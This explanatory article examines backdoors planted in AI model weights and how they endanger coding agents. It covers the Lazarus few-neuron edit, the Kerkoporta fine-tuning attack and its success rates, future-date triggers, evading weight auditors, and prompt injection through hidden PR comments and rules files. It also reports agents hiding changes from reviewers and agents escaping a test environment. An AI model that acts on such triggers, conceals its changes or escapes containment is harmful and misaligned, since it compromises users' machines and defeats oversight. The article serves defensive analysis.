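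A signature gives evidence of who published a file. The publisher calculates a checksum of the weights and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed the checksum, then recalculate the checksum to verify that no weight has changed. Nguyen and colleagues cite a proposal to sign models and attach signed records of how the models were made.

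Signing model weights helps any organisation that uses official releases, because a stolen Hugging Face token would no longer be enough to pass off altered weights as the developer's. The thief would also need the signing key, which the developer can keep elsewhere. Developers can also sign checkpoints between stages of training to detect changes in storage. Hobbyists gain less, since an anonymous uploader can sign a tampered model, and the signature would correctly identify that uploader as its source.

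Users of hosted models can't check a signature unless they receive the model file. They can ask the host for the model's exact version and checksum, but they have to trust that the host is using that file. If the model is open-weight, they can run the official checkpoint elsewhere and compare its answers with the host's. This might reveal that the host has substituted a cheaper model, but it would miss a backdoor unless the test happened to include the trigger.

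None of these checks protects anyone from a dishonest developer. Checking a signature doesn't involve running the model, so it can prove who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the model behaves well. If a developer adds a backdoor before signing, or an employee does so without the developer's knowledge, users who download a fixed version from the official source and check its signature will still get the tampered file.

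A valid signature also does not rule out harmful behaviour that nobody intended. CrowdStrike could have used one to confirm that it was testing the right DeepSeek-R1 file, but the model would still have written less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. A public body worried about such behaviour has to test the model on its own work, check important decisions with a different developer's model, and limit the harm that wrong output can do.

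## What changes when the model can act on its own

A chat model with altered weights can only produce text, so an attacker needs someone to read the text and act on it. With an agent, the attacker no longer needs that person, because a program called a harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, reads each reply and runs any command in it. An agent with a terminal can therefore start an attacker's program on the user's machine even if the model came in a safetensors file, which contains no code. The file format protects the user only while the model loads, and the harness runs the attacker's command later, as it would any other command from the model.

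If a model can run commands, altered weights can make it run one that collects passwords, much as malware would. This weakens the argument that thieves will always prefer malware, which rested partly on a wrong answer being of little use to someone who wants passwords.

Agents also read far more text in which a trigger might appear. After each command, the harness adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again to choose the next step, so the model reads file contents, error messages, web pages and dates that the user may never look at. If each step had an independent 1% chance of containing the trigger, the chance of encountering it at least once would pass 50% at the 69th step.

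### Seven neurons and a command

In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe Lazarus, a method that makes a model issue an attacker's command by editing fewer than ten of its neurons.

The neurons are units in the final layer of the network. They all receive the same list of numbers, h, which represents the text so far. Neuron n calculates an activation aₙ(h) and multiplies it by its own fixed list of numbers, dₙ. The layer then adds up the results from all N neurons:

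a₁(h)d₁ + a₂(h)d₂ + … + a_N(h)d_N

Each dₙ makes some tokens more likely to come next and others less likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites a dormant neuron so that its activation stays near zero until the trigger appears, then jumps, making one chosen token the most likely. Once the model has produced that token, h changes, and the next edited neuron supplies the next token. A command of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons, and a short command is enough for an attacker because it can download a program of any length.

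Lazarus is a form of direct editing, though an attacker can reduce its side effects by training only the edited neurons for a few hundred steps.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B. They fitted the edits on 23 recorded agent sessions, seven of which contained the trigger. In tests on other sessions, the model predicted the attacker's command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present. The attack was less effective on Qwen3.6-27B, which, with six edited neurons, predicted the command 51.0% of the time after fitting on 23 sessions and 83.7% after fitting on 2,393. The researchers still describe Qwen and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, as "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's results.

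The altered Nemotron never predicted the command in 2,169 test sessions without the trigger. That result is still consistent with the model predicting the command by accident in about one session in 700, and a single accident in front of an observant user could expose the backdoor.

Benchmark scores gave little sign of the edits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for agents that use a terminal, the original Qwen completed 41 of 88 tasks and two edited copies completed 37 each. Each model had one attempt per task, so chance could easily explain the four-task gap.

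Much of the method came from an AI agent. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, had asked Claude to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, with finding the core idea on its own in February 2026. This is stronger evidence that attackers don't need expertise than *TrojanMaxxing*, where the agents worked from a written method. However, experts spent the following months turning Claude's idea into a reliable technique.

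### From predicted commands to executed ones

The 98.8% figure is the share of recorded agent sessions in which the model correctly predicted every token of the attacker's command. Zeng and colleagues gave the model each recording and checked its predictions one token at a time, supplying the correct token before checking the next. The result therefore does not mean that an attacker would take over 98.8% of agents. The researchers acknowledge that tests with agents acting freely would help to establish whether complete attacks work too.

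Their main tests also used a short, harmless command on its own. A harness ignores a command unless it is in the right format, and formats differ between harnesses. When the researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B for a complete, correctly formatted action, the success rate ranged from 26.2% to 74.8%.

TechRadar describes one live run of Nemotron with ten edited neurons. The agent spent three turns repairing a server program as asked. When the server returned an ordinary connection error, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. This is good evidence that the attack can work from start to finish, but one run can't show how often it would.

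Better evidence on that question comes from a different kind of backdoor. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran whole agents and counted an attack as successful only if the harness carried out the harmful action and the action had its intended effect. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks. In the poisoned examples, the trigger appeared in the result of a tool call, and the model responded by deleting the project, leaking every command run on the machine or giving an outsider control of the machine. Each poisoned example was paired with a clean version to teach the model to respond to the trigger and not to the surrounding text.

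The researchers then put the trigger into five popular GitHub projects and gave the agents ordinary tasks in them. When half of the training data was poisoned, the attacks succeeded 84.1% to 94.8% of the time, depending on the model and the action. When a quarter was poisoned, the rate was 32.7% to 63.4%. Few outsiders could poison half of someone else's dataset, but an attacker who publishes a finished model chooses all of its training data.

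| Test | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus, short command | The model predicts the command in a recorded session | 98.8% to 99.7% on Nemotron-Terminal-8B; 51.0% to 83.7% on Qwen3.6-27B |
| Lazarus, complete action | The model predicts the whole action in the harness's format | 26.2% and 74.8% in two formats from the fitting data; 40.0% in a new one |
| Kerkoporta, harness used in training (Claude Code) | The harness runs the action and it has its intended effect | 91.0% and 97.0% |
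| Kerkoporta, unfamiliar harnesses | The harness runs the action and it has its intended effect | 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi; 37.3% and 63.0% in Codex |

Syros and colleagues think the attack did worst in Codex because that harness requires commands in a different structure. An attacker who doesn't know which harness a victim uses should therefore expect a lower success rate than the best ones reported.

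An attacker can also exploit differences between harnesses. The researchers trained a second backdoor that needed both the trigger and a tool that only Claude Code offers. It worked in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one, but never in Pi. Even a tester who knew the trigger would have missed the backdoor if they ran the model only in Pi.

Defenders might catch Kerkoporta by reading the agent's reasoning. The backdoor carried over to unfamiliar projects only when the poisoned examples included written reasoning in which the model noted the trigger and decided to act on it. Without that reasoning, the success rate on those projects fell to 1.0% for one model and zero for the other. A defender who reads only the agent's final report might see nothing but the finished task. Lazarus probably leaves no such warning in the reasoning, since its edited neurons force the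 model to output the command directly.

The fine-tuning also made the models worse at coding, and Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reverse the decline. This worked for the smaller model, which scored 35.6% on a terminal benchmark, compared with the original's 31.0%. They argue that better scores would give victims a reason to adopt the backdoored model. But the original had not had the extra reinforcement learning, so the gain may have nothing to do with the attack. For the larger model, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would have led buyers to choose the original, which scored 54.3%. The backdoored version scored 47.4% before the reinforcement learning and 47.3% after it.

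*Malice in Agentland* (2025), by Léo Boisvert and colleagues, had already shown that a much smaller share of poisoned data can be enough. Poisoning as little as 2% of the recorded sessions used to train an agent made it leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when it met the trigger. The attack also worked when the researchers started from a backdoored base model and trained it on clean sessions. Companies that download a base model and train it into an agent may therefore not remove a backdoor it already contains.

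The other experiments add less. Haryati and Zychlinski's *Model-as-a-Trojan*, and the backdoor that ProjectDiscovery put into a seven-billion-weight coding model, mainly show how cheap it is to make a model that leaks secrets. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn security teams that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. Three of these researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the warning shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it.

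### Whether an AI auditor would notice

Microsoft had seen no attacker use Lazarus when it announced the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The company recommends having AI agents inspect weights before deployment, and Zeng and colleagues tested how well this works.

Two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each audited 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. They had up to two hours per checkpoint and no original to compare it with. Astra identified 83 of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged only one clean checkpoint. But it gave no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none of the clean checkpoints for use. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones.

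A simpler detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the weights of the final layer, caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints in its test and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. That error rate would be acceptable for a company choosing between a few models but not for a hub with millions. The test was fairly easy, because all the edited checkpoints, in both the training and test sets, were variants of the same three models made with the same method.

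Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security firm Exabeam, thinks Microsoft's framing "gets ahead of the evidence". In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he accepts that the research justifies preparation but complains that Microsoft's article gives no operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for AI auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor would catch edits an attacker designed to evade it.

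The technical paper addresses some of this by reporting detection and false-alarm rates, though these come from an experiment rather than daily use. His last objection still holds, because Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on their own family of edits, and an attacker could run the same detector privately and keep adjusting a backdoor until the detector missed it.

Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights. Microsoft reasons that legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. In Tanveer's forensic tests, his direct edit to Phi-2 likewise stood out far more than a fine-tuned backdoor did. Comparing weights should therefore work well against Lazarus and much less well against Kerkoporta, whose creators planted the backdoor through fine-tuning.

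### The earlier calculation with agents

With an agent, the estimate of how many downloads lead to harm needs one more factor, the share of users who connect the model to a terminal. Suppose that people again run 30% of the 2,428 downloads and that 20% of those users run the model as an agent with a terminal. The trigger occurs for half of them, and the attack succeeds in 90% of those cases. The attacker can expect

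2,428 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 66 compromised machines.

For the same number of downloads, the backdoored chat model produced 0.73 successes, while malware that starts when the model loads produced 656 infections, about 900 times as many. In this example, the ratio falls to ten.

Most of the increase comes from how often the trigger occurs rather than from autonomy. The trigger is now 50 times as likely to occur, and a triggered output is nine times as likely to cause harm, but only one user in five counts. If the trigger still occurred for only 1% of users, the attacker could expect about 1.3 compromises, less than twice the figure for the chat model. The argument therefore depends on whether an attacker can find a trigger that half of all agents will encounter but testers won't.

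A future date is a good trigger for the attacker because, unlike other common triggers, it is unlikely to be discovered early. No one encounters it before that day unless a tester changes the clock. Every agent that reads the date that day could then run the command within hours of the others, too quickly for the first victims to warn the rest. But the attack fails if people have stopped using the model by then, and many switch to newer models within months.

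The 90% success rate is also a high estimate if victims use a variety of harnesses. At 40%, the total falls to 29. That rate is close to the results for Codex with the smaller Kerkoporta model and for Lazarus in an unfamiliar format.

Even so, the economics look much better for a thief. In the earlier example, someone who spent $30 on a backdoored chat model needed each success to be worth about $9,000 to match the income from malware. With 66 successes, each needs to be worth only about $100. That is still ten times what each success with malware needs to be worth, but a company's cloud keys could easily be worth more.

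The attacker gives up some secrecy in return, because a command that downloads a program usually includes an address and may remain in the agent's logs. Even so, an investigator who finds the command would probably suspect a web page, a template or a software package before the weights. If the company cleans the machine and reinstalls the same model, it will reinstall the backdoor too.

### Other attacks on agents

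Autonomy also raises the harm from other attacks. A tampered template can make an agent run a command just as altered weights can, and the attackers Düzgün found had already tried this on people who let agents use their computers. Under the same assumptions as before, and with the 80% success rate that Fogel and colleagues measured for their template attack, 2,428 downloads would lead to about 58 compromises. The difference between this and the earlier estimate of 66 is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. Altering a template also takes a few lines of text.

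Prompt injection doesn't require the victim to download a model. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a code comment, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes an example found by the security company Manifold. Someone who proposes a change to a software project can include a comment in the description that the web page doesn't display. Microsoft's connector still passes the comment to a reviewer's agent, which has all of the reviewer's access. In Manifold's demonstration, the agent started an automated job in another project, read a confidential page there and posted its contents where the attacker could see them. The attack worked with two different coding agents without any change to their models.

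Criminals have also attacked the software around agents. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 someone used a contributor's compromised account to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's public projects. The files started a credential-stealing program when a developer opened the project in any of several coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories.

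In November, attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit, and collected cloud, GitHub and Hugging Face credentials. The toolkit normally has about 192,500 downloads a month, around 80 times the total for Düzgün's five models. Far fewer people must have installed the malicious releases, because the Python Package Index, which hosts the toolkit, quarantined both. But the toolkit already had users, while someone publishing a backdoored model would have to attract them.

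Autonomy makes weight tampering more dangerous, but not much more attractive to an ordinary thief. Malicious packages and stolen accounts still reach more people, and templates and prompt injection offer similar control over an agent for less work. Weight tampering is a particularly weak option for an attacker who has to supply the trigger. In the *Kerkoporta* tests, the trigger had to be in a project that the agent was reading. Anyone who can put text there could try prompt injection instead, without first persuading the victim to adopt a model.

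Weight tampering does have one clear advantage over prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to get the model to accept a malicious instruction. In NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, the coding tool Cursor refused a command that researchers had planted in a GitHub issue, although it did install a malicious package from a proposed change. Developers are also training models to resist such instructions and adding filters to detect them. A backdoored model needs no instructions at the moment of attack, and its trigger can be an ordinary date or error message that a filter would have no reason to flag. This advantage will grow if defences against prompt injection improve.

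### Limiting what an agent can do

A company can limit the damage without knowing which of these attacks it faces. When the aim is theft, Haryati and Zychlinski's three conditions (automatic execution, a readable secret and an open network) matter just as much for prompt injection and tampered templates, so removing any one of them helps against all of these attacks.

Microsoft recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs. An agent that fixes a website's layout doesn't need the password to the customer database, and it can't leak a password it doesn't have. When an agent does need credentials, they can be short-lived. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, interviewed about the malicious toolkit, advises that build systems use credentials that expire within an hour. A thief could still misuse them during that hour, but couldn't sell them or use them a week later.

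Isolation limits what a harmful command can reach. The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and the company deletes the machine after each job, along with any malware on it. Isolation also protects against malicious code in a model file if the model loads inside an isolated machine too. Many companies run the model on one server and the agent's commands on another. Isolating only the second server would contain a harmful command from a backdoored model but leave the model server exposed to a malicious pickle file.

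Network limits stop an agent from contacting any address that isn't on an approved list. They would block a command that downloads a program from an unknown server, as the command in the live Lazarus demonstration does. But the list usually has to include some sites where outsiders can publish or store files. Attackers have already used Hugging Face to distribute malware and hold stolen data, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through the only server they could reach.

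Human approval addresses the remaining condition. In its demonstration, Manifold switched off the prompts that ask the reviewer to approve each action. With the prompts on, the reviewer might have wondered why a code review needed an automated job in someone else's project. But the agent had permission to take every action in the sequence, so a reviewer who checked only permissions would have approved them all. People who have to approve dozens of routine commands a day will also start to skim, so it makes more sense to require approval for a few serious actions, such as sending data outside the company or changing permissions, than for everything.

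If a company uses several of these controls, none has to be very effective. Suppose reviewers stop half of the harmful commands, half of the remaining agents have no useful secret to leak, and network limits block 80% of what is left. If the controls fail independently, the 66 compromises fall to about three. These percentages are assumptions too, but the same controls would reduce the estimate for tampered templates by the same proportion. They also work without anyone finding a backdoor first.

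### Harm within an agent's permissions

These limits work against agents that try to do something they shouldn't be able to do, but they work poorly when an agent deliberately does its own job badly. A coding agent needs permission to write code, and code with a hidden flaw looks much like any other code. Isolating the agent doesn't help, because people take the finished code out of the isolated machine and use it.

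Researchers have shown this with unaltered models. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an experiment in which a malicious software library wrote a file of instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent then added a five-minute delay to a program and left the change out of its summary for the human reviewer. OpenAI replied that the attack added little to the risk of using a compromised library. That is a fair judgement of the attacker's access, since the library could already run code, but the experiment also showed that a reviewer can't rely on an agent's account of its work.

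Pillar Security got a similar result with rules files, which developers share to tell coding assistants what style to follow. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, hidden text in one file made GitHub Copilot and Cursor add an outside script to a web page without mentioning it. Cursor and GitHub responded that users are responsible for checking what they use.

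An attacker can get an agent to write insecure code by hiding text in a rules file or an instruction file, which is easier than tampering with its weights. But a developer who suspects one of these files can open it and look for the hidden text. If the behaviour is in the weights, the developer has no such text to find, and the agent may keep adding flaws to every project it works on.

Careful review of the code itself helps, but less than it might seem over a long period. If reviewers catch 90% of planted flaws and a backdoored agent plants one a month, the chance that at least one gets through within a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. If reviewers catch 99%, the chance falls to about 11%.

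Approval rules are even weaker when the harm comes from something the agent fails to do. A company might use an agent to sort through security alerts and pass the serious ones to its staff. If a backdoor makes the agent dismiss alerts about one particular intruder, the agent can do so without running a forbidden command, sending anything outside the company or asking for permission. The company would have to check a random sample of the dismissed alerts, and a 1% sample would probably miss an intruder who had set off only five alerts.
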